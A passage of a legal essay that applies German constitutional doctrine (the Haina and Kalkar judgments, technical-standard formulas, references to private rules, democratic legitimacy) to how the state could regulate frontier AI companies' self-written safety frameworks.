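
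Hesse's better reason was that it wanted to keep the forensic hospitals in the same organisation as ordinary psychiatric ones, which it said made it easier to recruit and train staff. The hospital's medical director added that most of the offenders had been psychiatric patients before and would need care again after their release. The court was wary of such testimony because the people giving it might be biased. It accepted the arrangement largely because of how Hesse had organised it.

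Public ownership was the first point in its favour. The company was private only in form, so it did not have to please investors or beat competitors. The judges saw that a commercial operator might have an incentive to detain patients for longer or to spend less on treating them. They did not have to decide whether a profit-making operator could ever be acceptable. Some German states had already gone further than Hesse. Hamburg's forensic hospital, for example, belongs to Asklepios, a private hospital group, as Reinke describes.

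The statute also required operators to prove their expertise and reliability, and the contract to secure enough staff, buildings and equipment at all times. Only the head of the hospital, the deputies and other senior doctors could make discretionary decisions that interfered with patients' basic rights, and all of them remained employees of the public agency. At Haina, this group consisted of six doctors and a psychologist.

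The ministry could issue general instructions to the company, and specific ones if the company broke the law or ignored the general ones. The head of the hospital had to obey the ministry but not the company's managers, at least on detention and treatment. He could instruct the nurses and veto appointments to his staff.

The statute placed the hospitals under the ministry's supervision without saying how the ministry could get information or enforce its instructions. The Federal Constitutional Court closed this gap by interpretation. It held that if a statute subjects the holder of conferred power to supervision, the supervisor has every power it needs to do both. The court left open whether those powers come with every conferral, even when the statute does not mention supervision. But it made clear that the authorities have a duty to supervise, as well as a right.

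Finally, the state must keep monitoring the arrangement. Conferral must not become "an escape by the state from its responsibility", and the legislature's belief that the arrangement works "must prove true in reality". Parliament and the ministry both have this duty, and neither secret contracts nor other limits on parliamentary control may obstruct it.

### Rules that a company writes for itself

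The Haina judgment is settled law only for power that the state has conferred. It does not directly cover AI companies, which have no power like the hospital's to lock people up in the name of the state. They do, however, answer to investors and face fierce competition, pressures that the court was relieved not to find at Haina. The state might still be held responsible on two other grounds, that it relies on the private rule and that third parties are in danger.

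Engel, in *A Constitutional Framework for Private Governance*, explains why the first ground fails. He imagines a voluntary doctors' association that enforces a code of good practice on its members. In his view the state isn't responsible for the harm a person suffers under the code, even if it deliberately left the field to the association, because allowing private rules is different from delegating public power. At most, the state has a duty to intervene. The same reasoning applies to a safety framework that a company adopts voluntarily. It would be different if a statute let a private evaluator forbid the release of a model, since the evaluator would then be exercising public power.

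Reliance is harder to define, and product safety law offers the best comparison. Franzius describes how EU law sets only the basic safety requirements and leaves the details to standards organisations. If a product meets the standard, the authorities presume that it is safe. Private certifiers do much of the checking, and the state checks the certifiers. Scholars disagree on whether these certifiers hold conferred power. Franzius argues that even if they do not, their work is not necessarily a purely private-law matter. The state has to supervise them because it has built its own safety regime on their work.

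A law could use safety frameworks in much the same way, for example by treating a company that follows its framework as having met its legal duties. Reinke argues that the more the state relies on private parties in such cases, the more certain it must be that they will do the job properly. This is a scholar's position, and no court has applied it to AI. The principle also applies only if the law attaches some consequence to the framework. A minister who declines to legislate because the companies seem to be behaving well is relying on their frameworks politically, but on Engel's argument this does not make the state answerable for the frameworks' contents.

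Danger to third parties is the ground that does not depend on a framework, because the duty to protect arises from the risk that a model might kill people. The framework becomes relevant when the state defends its decision not to act. Engel accepts that a government may refrain from acting if private rules already give the people they are meant to benefit legitimate and proportionate protection. But a government can only make that argument if it knows what the rules achieve, and it can learn at most what the company intends from a published framework.

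Augsberg writes in *Selbstreferenz als Gesetzgebungsprogramm?* that compensation after the event cannot by itself fulfil the state's duty to protect people's physical integrity. This is obvious for a catastrophe, which might leave few victims alive to sue. Augsberg also warns that a state that tried to eliminate every risk would rule out innovation altogether, because anything new is risky while it is still unknown.

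| Ground | Does it apply to safety frameworks? | What the state owes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferred power | No, as companies have no official powers | A statutory basis, instructions, supervision and continued monitoring | Settled law since the 2012 judgment at the latest |
| Reliance | Only if a law attaches consequences to a framework | Assurance that the private rule works, increasing with the degree of reliance | Scholarly position, here by analogy |
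| Danger to third parties | Yes, if there is a coherent account of the danger | Protection that is not manifestly unsuitable or far too weak | Settled duty, lightly reviewed |

Engel has an argument for stricter review, but it does not help the public much here. He thinks courts are right to be cautious when two private freedoms conflict, but should be less cautious when someone has to live under private rules that lack democratic safeguards. The state might then owe that person at least a decent procedure. Here he is concerned with the doctors whom the association governs. A safety framework governs only the company that wrote it, and the people at risk are outside it, like the doctors' patients. Engel finds it "not implausible" that the state could owe patients better private rules, but only because he thinks an association enjoys weaker protection than an individual or a business pursuing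 its own freedom. That reason does not apply to an AI company, because it is a business.

The state's strongest reason to examine the frameworks is therefore its reliance on them. Danger also obliges the state to act, but it could meet that duty in many other ways. Awkwardly, a government that builds its law on company frameworks takes on more responsibility than one that ignores them. A cautious ministry might conclude that ignoring them is safer, and the duty to protect would do little to stop it because courts enforce that duty so lightly.

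### Company rights and foreign companies

The state also has duties towards the companies. Article 12 protects their freedom to pursue an occupation, Article 14 their property and Article 5(3) freedom of research. A law that interferes with these rights must pass the proportionality test, which Engel sets out in four steps: the law must have a legitimate aim, it must help to achieve that aim, no milder measure may be equally effective, and the burden on the company must not be excessive.

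Protecting life is a legitimate aim, and giving an authority the power to review safety frameworks would help achieve it. The dispute would be over whether milder measures would suffice. Requiring a company to report test results burdens it less than requiring it to obtain a licence before each release. If an authority could read the report and act in time, a court might consider a licence unnecessary. But if a released model could do irreversible damage within days, a report would come too late, and the case for a licence would be much stronger.

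Engel would also require the state to explain why public rules are preferable to the private ones they replace. He expects this to be easy in most cases, because only public rules come with safeguards for democracy and the rule of law. Private rule-makers may try to show that their rules protect people much better. If this is unclear, the state may prevail. But it may not intervene merely to keep private rule-makers from competing with it.

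The Basic Law has no clause that lets ordinary statutes restrict freedom of research, so the state must invoke another constitutional value, such as the right to life, to restrict it. How far training a commercial model counts as research is an open question, though laboratory experiments have a better claim than the sale of a finished product.

Article 19(3) of the Basic Law extends basic rights to domestic legal persons where the nature of the right permits, so an American parent company is less able to invoke them than a German one. This helps the German state only a little, because foreign companies are also the hardest for it to control.

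A duty to intervene makes little sense where the state has no power over the private rule-maker, and Engel lists this lack of power as a government's first defence. He doesn't regard the defence as absolute, because Germany could use diplomacy or seize the company's property in Germany. Both options have serious drawbacks, which the government may weigh against the benefit. For AI, the most obvious means of pressure is restricting access to the market, which EU law now largely governs. A German sales ban would not help against every danger, since it would not stop a thief from copying a model in California or a pathogen from crossing the border.

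The woman in the collider case wanted Germany to use its membership of an international organisation to make an experiment abroad safer. The court did not have to decide whether Germany would have been obliged to do so if the danger had been real. Most plausibly, the duty to protect still applies but requires only what the state can do, such as regulating use in Germany and pressing for rules in the EU and elsewhere.

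### Is guarantee responsibility a rule at all?

Some scholars think guarantee responsibility describes how the modern state works but does not prescribe any action. Franzius complains that writers constantly invoke the shift from performing tasks to guaranteeing them but have not worked it out as legal doctrine. He calls the guaranteeing state a *rhetorische Floskel*, an empty phrase, unless public bodies also receive suitable instruments. He values the idea for bringing order to the many forms of privatisation, but warns against expecting more from the state of the future than present law can deliver.

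The objection is serious for AI, because saying that the state "guarantees" the safety of frontier models does not specify which authority must act, what it must examine, or who can go to court if it does nothing.

A second criticism concerns the private side. The public lawyer Jörn Axel Kämmerer, quoted by Reinke, doubts that a public task can be neatly separated from its performance. A private firm does not usually see itself as the state's assistant. It has its own economic interests, which differ from the state's and which basic rights protect. AI companies fit this description better than most of the firms Kämmerer had in mind, because they never accepted a public task.

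Augsberg discusses the worry that self-regulation blurs responsibility. In a traditional hierarchy, everyone knows which official made a decision, and voters can ultimately pass judgment. Under self-regulation, if a model caused a disaster after its developer had followed a legally accepted framework, the ministry could blame the company, and the company could reply that it had complied with the law.

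Defenders reply that the state keeps its responsibility in a changed form. It answers for whether the decision was right rather than for having made it. Augsberg suspects that this makes matters even less transparent. His concern has merit, because it is much easier to find out who signed a document than whether a complicated system of private and public checks was good enough.

A better reply concedes part of the criticism. Reinke himself writes that the levels of responsibility are only usable if lawyers can translate them into existing law. On this view, the duties come from Article 2(2), the democracy principle and individual statutes, and guarantee responsibility is a name for what they have in common. The 2012 judgment shows that the concept can have some legal effect, since the court derived a duty to monitor from the state's responsibility for proper performance. But the state had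 conferred public power in that case, and the court tied the duty closely to democratic control.

The critics are therefore right that nobody can deduce a licensing system for AI from the word "guarantee". The state may still have obligations, but anyone who makes a demand of it has to say which provision supports that demand, and some demands are much better founded than others.

### What the state would have to be able to do

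The first requirement is a right to information. The 2012 judgment establishes this right where the state has conferred power and provided for supervision. It applies to safety frameworks only by analogy, and the analogy is strongest if a law relies on them. The legislature would then have to give an authority access to what the public does not see, including complete test results, unredacted risk reports and records of failures. The authority could look for lapses such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers instead of waiting for the company to report them. Companies would have no duty to give the authority this access until a statute required it.

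An authority must be able to understand the information it receives. Burgi, cited by Reinke, warns that the state's right to the final decision can become an empty shell when officials lack expertise, the administration has cut its capacity and nobody outside can retrace a complex process. Franzius observes that supervision requires knowledge, and that a state that involves private parties comes to depend on theirs. He wants authorities to learn continuously and to combine private knowledge with their own, but notes that there are limits to how far they may make companies responsible for supplying that knowledge.

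For frontier AI, this means the state needs to employ people who can test a model themselves. OpenAI assessed Astra's cyber capabilities within days, and an authority that had to hire a consultant first would have been too late to question the conclusion. No German court has held that Article 2(2) requires a particular number of experts, so the argument for employing them rests mainly on scholarship and common sense.

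The state would also have to review the arrangement regularly. The duty to monitor is settled law for conferred power, and by analogy it should apply to a statute that depends on company frameworks. Companies revise their frameworks so often that reviews at fixed intervals would not be enough. A significant change to a framework or a serious incident should also trigger a review. The legislature's assumptions must hold in reality, so the reviewers would have to examine what a company does as well as what it has written. Parliament would need enough of the results to judge whether its law still works, even if some details had to stay confidential.

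Lastly, the state needs a reserve power to act. The tools that Reinke lists depend on the state being able to take a task back, as Hesse could take back a hospital. The state could take back the decision on safety, though no German ministry could take over the development of a frontier model, and few people would want it to try. An authority might order stronger safeguards, replace a company's capability threshold with its own, or prohibit the use of a model in Germany, as far as EU law allows. A public laboratory that can test models would serve the purpose of a parallel public service, since the state could rely on its own tests when it no longer trusts a company's results. Parliament would have to create these powers before an emergency, because an authority needs a statutory basis to interfere with a company's rights.

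## What parliament must decide and how law may borrow private rules

An authority needs a statute to demand test results or stop a release, and parliament must decide how much that statute settles. Parliament could define the acceptable risk itself, leave the question to a ministry, or refer to rules that companies have already written. The essential-matters rule (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*) limits this choice by reserving the most important decisions for parliament.

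*Reichweite der Wesentlichkeitslehre*, by the federal parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2015), explains that the rule determines both which matters need a statute and how detailed the statute must be. For example, parliament must set the main conditions for expelling a pupil, above all if the expulsion closes off a whole type of school. It may let a ministry decide when a pupil has to repeat a year, because that intrudes much less and no parliament could sensibly regulate all the details.

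The Federal Constitutional Court looks mainly at how deeply a rule intrudes on basic rights. Lawyers also ask how many people it affects and how long its effects last. Political controversy is not decisive for the court, which let schools teach the reformed German spelling without a special statute. But a matter may change so fast, or require so much technical knowledge, that parliament would do more harm than good by legislating the details. The research service concludes that no clear test exists.

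There are strong arguments both for having parliament decide the details of frontier AI regulation itself and for letting it delegate them, because a catastrophe could kill very many people but the technology changes within months. Nuclear power posed the same difficulty in the 1970s, which is why the leading case on what parliament must decide concerns a reactor.

### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972 the authorities granted the first partial permit for a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium as new fuel, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked, lost in the lower court and appealed (*Kalkar Case 1*, extracts translated in Kommers 1997).

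In August 1977 the higher administrative court in Münster asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act was constitutional in so far as it allowed breeder reactors. Section 7 allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology, but it did not list the permitted types of reactor. The Münster judges thought a breeder would have such far-reaching consequences that parliament had to decide on it specifically. They relied on the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law, according to the abstract *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*.

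The federal government replied that the Münster court had stretched the essential-matters rule too far, an argument outlined in *快滋生反應器核電廠案* (1978), a Chinese translation of the Federal Constitutional Court's decision. The Bundestag paper *Drucksache 8/1940* shows that, in case it lost, the government was also considering an amendment that would list the permitted reactor types and restrict breeders. Parliament could therefore have been more specific if it had wanted to.

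The Federal Constitutional Court held on 8 August 1978 that it did not have to be. The judges rejected the idea that parliament must take every fundamental decision, since the Basic Law gives some of them to others, such as the chancellor, who sets the general guidelines of policy. But they held that only the legislature could decide whether to permit nuclear power at all, because the decision so deeply affects citizens' freedom, equality and living conditions. The legislature also had to set the basic rules for licensing reactors.

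Parliament had made both decisions in the Atomic Energy Act, and the judges read the Act as covering breeder reactors. Parliament did not have to declare separately that it accepted their risks. Since Section 7 settled the essential questions of licensing, parliament could let the authorities decide whether a particular reactor was safe enough.

The remaining complaint was that "necessary precaution" is vague. In the court's view, how precise a law must be depends on its subject, and knowledge about technical safety keeps changing. Open wording obliges operators to keep up with that knowledge. The court called this "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and thought that rigid rules, if parliament could write them at all, would be "regression at the expense of safety".

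### The duty to look again

The court attached a condition to this freedom. The constitution may require parliament to re-examine the law if unforeseen developments call the basis of its decision into question. All branches of the state must try to recognise dangers in time.

In 1978 parliament did not yet have to act, partly because Kalkar was only a prototype. The court expected a decision on large-scale use in the 1990s at the earliest. It also saw no legal criteria for judging whether the feared dangers would materialise and left that forecast to politicians, which makes parliament's duty hard to enforce.

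Parliament returned to the issue four months after the ruling, when the agenda of the Deutscher Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978) listed motions on the Kalkar reactor and on a commission of inquiry. The commission then compared whole energy systems, not just reactors, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht der Enquete-Kommission „Zukünftige Kernenergie-Politik"* (1980).

By analogy, a German law on frontier AI would need the same kind of re-examination, and much sooner, because an AI company can offer a new model to millions of users on the day it finishes its tests. Kalkar was one prototype, and Germany had more than a decade to study it before deciding on others.

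### Residual risk

The court accepted that a legislature that insisted on absolute certainty that a technology is safe would have to ban almost all technology. Under its standard of "practical reason", a licence is lawful if, judged by the state of science and technology, serious damage appears practically excluded. All citizens have to bear the remaining risk, called residual risk (*Restrisiko*).

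The accepted probability also has to fall as the possible harm grows. Marburger's 1981 lecture on technical risk, *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, defines risk as probability multiplied by damage. An accident that would kill 10 people and has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 has an expected loss of 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 deaths a year. An accident that would kill a million people would need a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million to have the same expected loss. These numbers are only an illustration. The court did not prescribe a ratio, and an authority might reasonably demand an even lower probability for a disaster on that scale.

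The judges derived this principle from the purpose of the Atomic Energy Act, so it does not automatically apply to AI. But Marburger shows that the principle is much older and broader than nuclear law. German police law has long treated even a remote possibility as a danger if enough is at stake. A court would probably read a statute on catastrophic AI risk the same way. METR's judgement that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July would then be a useful starting point, but an authority would still have to ask whether the risk was low enough given the size of the possible harm.

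Marburger doubts the part of the decision that, taken literally, makes the limits of human knowledge the only limit on the required precautions, regardless of cost. He thinks this cannot be right, because engineers can improve almost any safety standard with enough money. In his view, cost is irrelevant when a danger is clear, but in the grey area between danger and acceptable risk, an operator may stop adding precautions when the probability of harm is small enough and further protection would cost far more than it is worth.

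Nobody can calculate where that point lies. Marburger asks whether danger begins at a probability of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million per plant per year, and answers that deciding this takes a value judgement. He also acknowledges that a safety standard for industrial technology accepts the statistically certain deaths of many people, which is a good reason for someone accountable to the public to set it.

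Lawrence (1989), in *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung*, criticises the concept more fundamentally. The court called residual risks "socially adequate", but Lawrence objects that this phrase states a conclusion without explaining which constitutional provision makes people bear them. He also takes up the criticism that authorities and courts examined each reactor on its own. Nuclear power's share of West German electricity rose from about 9 per cent in 1975 to 36 per cent in 1985, but no licensing procedure dealt with the total. Similarly, the total risk from AI may grow a great deal even if every developer can truthfully argue, as Anthropic's policy allows, that its own models add little to the existing danger.

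Citizens have to bear the residual risk of a technology that parliament permits, but parliament may later decide that they should not have to. The court largely upheld the accelerated nuclear phase-out, as it announced in *Die Dreizehnte Novelle des Atomgesetzes ist im Wesentlichen mit dem Grundgesetz vereinbar* (2016). *Deutschland darf Kernenergie nicht willkürlich verbieten* (2018), a flyer from the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, still quotes the Kalkar passage to argue that Germany may not ban nuclear power arbitrarily.

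### Three formulas for how safe is safe enough

German safety statutes rarely contain figures. They usually state an aim and add one of three phrases that set the level of protection. The Kalkar decision ranks these phrases, and the Justice Ministry's drafting manual, *Handbuch der Rechtsförmlichkeit* (2024), still uses that order.

The *generally recognised rules of technology* (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*) are the least strict standard. They are the methods that practitioners have tried and found reliable. An authority or court only has to find out what most practitioners think, which is fairly easy, but the law then lags behind new developments.

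The *state of the art* (*Stand der Technik*) is stricter. It covers advanced methods that leading experts generally believe will achieve the statute's aim. A method can qualify before most firms use it, but if it has not been proven in practice, it should at least have been tested successfully where possible. A company can't defend an outdated method by showing that its competitors use it too. The authority can no longer just count opinions and has to examine disputed technical facts.

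The *state of science and technology* (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*) is the strictest standard and applies where the potential danger is very high, as in nuclear law. It requires the precautions that leading scientists and engineers consider necessary based on the latest findings. Under the Kalkar decision, the authority must refuse the licence if a necessary precaution is not yet technically possible.

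Which findings count is less clear than this ranking suggests. Marburger would take outsiders' research as seriously as the majority view, but only if it has survived experimental tests. The Bundesministerium der Justiz uses a broader definition, which covers the latest scientifically defensible findings. The difference could decide a case about AI. Nobody can run a realistic experiment on whether a model would help a terrorist cause an epidemic, so under Marburger's test an authority might have to disregard a well-argued warning. The ministry's definition suits such a danger better.

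All three phrases move work from parliament to the authorities and, if someone sues, to the courts. Critics say this overburdens the authorities and courts and leaves investors unsure what they must build. The legal scholar Rudolf Lukes therefore proposed expert bodies whose decisions would have the force of law. Marburger agrees that legislators can overdo open wording. He mocks the Chemicals Act of 1980, which refers to the "state of scientific knowledge" and the "state of scientific findings" without explaining the difference. But he would rather use existing private standards to supply the details than create new law-making bodies.

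### How a statute can borrow a private standard

An engineer checking a concrete ceiling needs to know how thick it must be, how to mix the concrete and where to put the steel. A statute that requires her to follow the recognised rules gives her little of this detail. She will usually find it in a DIN standard, written by committees of experts and interested parties.

According to an article in DGUV Forum (2018), the appeal court in Hamm held that DIN standards only have "the character of a commentary". The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, said in 1998 that a DIN standard may reflect the recognised rules of technology or fall behind them. A builder who follows an outdated standard can therefore still do defective work.

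A statute can give the standard more weight in several ways. With a *fixed reference*, it names a particular edition, such as the March 2024 edition. That text then binds citizens, authorities and courts as if parliament had written it into the statute. If DIN publishes a new edition, the law stays the same until parliament changes the reference. The constitution allows this because parliament can read what it adopts, but the law soon becomes outdated. Marburger found that German safety law rarely used this method.

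A *dynamic reference* points to whatever version is current. It keeps the law up to date, but DIN could then change people's legal duties without a vote in parliament. Marburger reports that, on the prevailing view, such a reference to private rules is unconstitutional if it directly creates a duty. His example is a provision requiring anyone who installs electrical equipment in rooms at risk of explosion to obey the rules of the VDE, the German association of electrical engineers. Article 80 of the Basic Law lets parliament authorise the government to make binding ordinances, but it must specify their content, purpose and extent. A dynamic reference would give a private association similar power without those limits.

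The Swiss federal drafting guide, quoted in *Rechtsfragen zu dynamisch-direkten Verweisen*, makes the same point about Swiss law. It warns that the private body can later change the rules against the legislature's will, so the reference amounts to a blank authorisation.

The Federal Constitutional Court has been less absolute than the prevailing view. In a 1978 case about notaries' fees (BVerfGE 47, 285), one legislature had referred to the rules of another. The court did not rule out dynamic references altogether, but warned that they can covertly shift the power to make law and that basic rights may restrict them further. In a 1983 case about miners' benefits (BVerfGE 64, 208), a state law referred to collective agreements between unions and employers. The court held that a legislature may not subject citizens without limit to rules that such private parties will write in future, but saw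 less of a problem if the content of those rules is essentially fixed in advance. A court would therefore ask how much the statute has already decided.

The usual solution is a *presumption clause*. The statute sets the duty in its own words, for example to follow the recognised rules of technology, and the law presumes compliance if a company has followed certain private standards. The Bundesministerium der Justiz gives the example of gas suppliers, who benefit from this presumption if they follow the rules of the German gas and water association.

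A supplier may choose another method, but must then prove that it also meets the statutory standard. Anyone who thinks the private rule is too weak may try to prove it. A judge must examine the question fully, and Marburger lets the presumption decide only if the evidence leaves the judge in doubt. In practice, most companies follow the private rule because it is the safest way to avoid trouble. The private body still has much influence, and a neighbour who doubts its work bears the burden of proof.

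The ministry is wary of this influence. It recommends naming a private body's rules directly in a statute only if the body has committed to a public procedure like DIN's and a contract gives the state enough influence. Otherwise, it suggests that an expert body first identify suitable rules and that the presumption begin only after an authority has decided to publish them. Germany's workplace safety rules work this way. A committee identifies them, and the labour ministry can publish them.

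### One duty, written four ways

Anthropic's capability threshold for biological weapons shows how much depends on the choice of words. Parliament could copy its description of the danger into a statute, which would work like a fixed reference, since Anthropic could not change the statute by revising its policy. The provision might then begin:

> A provider may release a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon only if ...

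It could continue with "the provider has taken precautions that follow the generally recognised rules of technology". An authority would then have to find out what most practitioners consider sufficient. Nearly all of them work for about a dozen companies, and the field is so young that it has hardly any proven rules. If most developers screened conversations with a weak classifier, that might be enough. Parliament would have set a legal duty, but industry practice would determine how much danger the public has to accept.

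If the law required "the state of the art", companies would have to match the most effective workable safeguards. A company could not excuse a weak classifier by showing that its rivals' classifiers were no better. This would matter, at least on paper, because Stelling and colleagues found a wide gap between the typical company's safeguards and the best ones. An authority would decide which safeguards count, but it could choose only from those that some developer had already made to work. A company that used the best classifier would probably have done its duty even if some dangerous answers got through.

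Under the standard "the state of science and technology", the authority would ask which precautions are necessary, whether or not anyone has built them. It would have to consider research from outside the companies, including work that contradicts their own tests. If no known safeguard made a catastrophe practically impossible, a company could not release its model. The authority would decide what risk remains acceptable, and a court could review its decision.

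Parliament could also use a dynamic reference, such as "the provider complies with its own safety framework, as currently in force". The provider would then decide how to test the model, which safeguards are sufficient and how much risk to accept. If it relaxed its framework, its legal duty would immediately become lighter.

| How the provision ends | Who supplies the content | Who in effect decides the acceptable risk |
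|---|---|---|
| Recognised rules of technology | Most practitioners, as an authority or court finds | The industry |
| State of the art | Leading experts, as an authority or court assesses them | The authority, within what developers have already made to work |
| State of science and technology | The latest research, as an authority or court assesses it | The authority |
| The company's current framework | The company | The company |

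The objection to the fourth version differs slightly from the one to Marburger's example. The VDE would impose its rules on other people, whereas the company would bind only itself and can hardly complain that somebody else is making law for it. A German court might accept the provision if it only made companies keep their promises and other law set the level of safety. But if the law required nothing more than compliance with the framework, parliament would have permitted a very dangerous product without deciding, or letting any public body decide, how much danger is acceptable. By analogy with Kalkar, that is an essential decision. No court has yet ruled on such a provision.

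A presumption clause would avoid this problem, though parliament should not simply name the companies' frameworks in it. These frameworks fail both of the ministry's conditions, because companies write them without a public procedure and no contract gives the state influence over them. An authority would first have to examine a framework and publish the parts it considers adequate. A company that followed those parts could rely on the presumption. If the company later changed those parts, the new version would have no legal effect until the authority had examined it.

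### Can parliament keep up with AI?

A sceptic might say that this is unrealistic because companies revise their frameworks so often that they would be testing for something else by the time parliament had defined a dangerous model.

In its Kalkar decision, the court largely accepted this point. It said that the executive is better equipped than parliament to assess risks and adjust safety measures as knowledge grows. Parliament can therefore write an open provision and leave the adjustments to an authority, as it did for nuclear power. The speed of AI development is a good argument against putting test procedures or computing limits into a statute that only parliament can change.

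The decision allows a statute to be worded openly, but it does not excuse parliament from passing one. Parliament had already decided that Germany should use nuclear energy, that every reactor needed a licence, and that operators had to meet the strictest of the three standards. Rapid technical change did not prevent it from making those decisions, and would not prevent a legislature from deciding whether a company may release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or who must first agree to the release.

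The decision also leaves the open questions to the executive and the courts, not to the applicant. The operator at Kalkar could propose safety systems, and its engineers probably knew more about them than anyone in the ministry, but it could not license its own reactor. A government that cited Kalkar to let AI companies judge their own safeguards would be ignoring this part of the decision.

Finally, the court's reasoning depends on a competent executive. An authority without its own experts cannot use the discretion an open provision gives it, so in practice the company decides. The analogy is weak here because German nuclear regulators could draw on technical inspection associations and expert commissions, which have no equally experienced counterparts for frontier AI.

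### Public limits, private methods

Together, these rules support the view that a public authority should set the acceptable risk and companies should supply the methods for staying within it. Most of this is settled law for nuclear power, but extending it to frontier AI is an inference by analogy. The demand is addressed to the legislature, and companies would have new duties only once it had acted. EU law now governs much of the field, so the German parliament could act only where EU law leaves it room, and the essential-matters rule does not bind the EU legislature.

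Parliament would decide which catastrophic harms the law covers, whether a company needs permission or only has to report, and which of the three standards applies. The potential harm is an argument for the strictest standard. Marburger goes further and infers from the state's duty to protect that the state must not permit a new technology until its risks are sufficiently controllable. This is a scholar's position, and courts review that duty only lightly, so they would be unlikely to enforce his view against a legislature that had chosen a milder standard.

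An authority would then turn the chosen standard into requirements that it can update. Marburger suggested something similar for nuclear law in 1981. He proposed that ordinances set the protective goals and basic safety principles, such as backup systems, and that private technical rules fill in the rest through presumption clauses. For AI, the authority might require that no single failure can disable all the safeguards against biological misuse. This would have been relevant to the contractor conversations for which Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off. Companies would work out how to meet the requirement, since they know their systems best.

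Marburger also considered numerical limits on risk. Most lawyers thought them unworkable, and he agreed that they were not yet feasible. But if the science ever became good enough, he wanted parliament to set the limits by statute and review them regularly. Nobody can yet calculate a reliable yearly probability that an AI model will contribute to an epidemic, so the authority would have to begin with a reasoned judgement in words. It should still publish that judgement. The companies hardly state in their frameworks how much risk they accept, so people now bear a residual risk that nobody has clearly described to them.

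Limits and methods are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because a company that chooses an easy test can keep its model below even a strict threshold. The authority would therefore need the power to reject a test that does not measure the danger, and to decide in case of doubt that a model has reached the threshold.

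## Who may make rules for others

Parliament can leave technical details to an authority because a minister answers to parliament for the authority's work. But doctors' chambers, unions and standards bodies also write rules in Germany, and no minister picks the people who write them. The Federal Constitutional Court has repeatedly decided when such groups may bind others. Its decisions would matter for AI if a legislature gave a company's safety framework legal force over other developers, or used it to set how much danger the public has to accept.

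### How courts test democratic legitimacy

Becker, in *The Principle of Democracy*, explains how German courts test whether an official decision derives from the people, as Article 20(2) of the Basic Law requires. The test covers every decision that binds somebody, as well as internal acts that prepare or contribute to such a decision. The decision must be traceable to voters in two ways.

One way officials get democratic legitimacy is through appointments. Voters elect the federal parliament, which elects the chancellor. The chancellor chooses the ministers, who appoint officials, who may appoint others. Even an official several appointments removed from the voters owes her post to them. If an industry association had picked her, this "unbroken chain of legitimation" would have a gap.

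An official's decisions also need democratic legitimacy in their content. Parliament sets out in a statute what she may decide, and her minister answers to parliament for how she applies it. A detailed statute leaves her little discretion, so it can partly make up for a long chain of appointments, but it can't replace the chain entirely. A properly appointed official still can't invent her own powers.

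Together, the two must reach a sufficient level of legitimacy (*Legitimationsniveau*). No court has quantified this level. In *Maßstäbe demokratischer Legitimation*, Brandl-Michel (2021) surveyed decades of judgments and scholarship and found that lawyers often mean fundamentally different things by the term.

Committees that mix officials with outsiders need an extra rule. Suppose nine people elect an official, only five of whom have democratic legitimacy. The four outsiders and one of the five could win an ordinary vote by 5 to 4. Under the principle of double majority, at least three of the five must also support the candidate. This prevents the outsiders from imposing a candidate on the members who answer to the people, though they can still influence the choice.

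In 1959 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a Bremen arrangement that let a conciliation board make final decisions on personnel matters in the civil service, as Brandl-Michel reports. The board had three members from the public employer and three from the staff side, and the president of the state parliament or a delegate chaired it. The court was concerned that a government cannot take responsibility for its civil service if a board accountable to nobody decides who works there. The court objected less to staff sharing in decisions on social matters, which carry less political weight.

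### Four rule-makers outside the ministry

Medical chambers are a classic case of functional self-government, in which a public-law body of the people affected makes rules within limits set by statute. Practising doctors must belong to one. In the 1960s the chambers' professional codes restricted what specialists could do outside their own field and barred them from using certain specialist titles together. Doctors who had lost in the professional courts took the matter to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht).

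The Federal Constitutional Court decided the case on 9 May 1972 (BVerfGE 33, 125). It approved of self-government in principle and held that Article 80's strict limits on government ordinances don't apply when a legislature lets a defined group of citizens settle its own affairs. But the legislature may not give up its influence on the content of the rules. The doctors could vote in their chamber, but the rules on specialists also affect patients and medical students, who could not vote there.

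The judges required the state parliaments themselves to pass the rules that create a professional status, such as the conditions for becoming a specialist and the minimum length of training. The chambers could regulate the rest, provided they didn't restrict doctors more than necessary. The restrictions in these cases went too far, so the doctors won. The Rheinisches Ärzteblatt, a medical chamber's journal, reported in July 1972 that the limits were meant partly to balance the profession's interests against the public's. It also expressed fear that legislatures might now interfere considerably in the chambers' work.

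The problem is more serious with wages, because the Collective Agreements Act of 1949 lets the responsible minister extend a collective agreement to everyone in the trade. An agreement between a union and employers normally binds only their members, as a 1964 judgment published by Haufe explains. Once it is extended, a small builder who never joined the employers' association may have to pay wages that his bigger competitors negotiated.

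The court upheld this system on 24 May 1977 (BVerfGE 44, 322). Reuter (1998) describes this line of thinking as leaving working life to unions and employers, with the legislature stepping in only where they cannot order it sensibly themselves. Still, their agreement alone could not bind the small builder, who had neither elected nor joined them.

The minister, who answered to parliament, supplied the missing legitimacy by deciding to extend the agreement, and the court considered this only just enough. The minister had to find that the extension was in the public interest. At the time, employers already bound by the agreement also had to employ at least half of the workers concerned. The minister could not change the text that the private parties had written, only make it binding on more people.

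The 2002 decision (BVerfGE 107, 59) concerned two associations that manage water along the rivers Lippe and Emscher in North Rhine-Westphalia. The state, the municipalities and certain companies must be members. In 1990 the state gave the associations' employees a third of the seats on the supervisory councils and boards of directors. These bodies can take part in decisions that restrict private rights, such as orders on how an owner may use land. A landowner could therefore be subject to a decision by people whom no minister had appointed. The Federal Administrative Court thought that the state needed direct influence over water management, and asked the constitutional court to rule.

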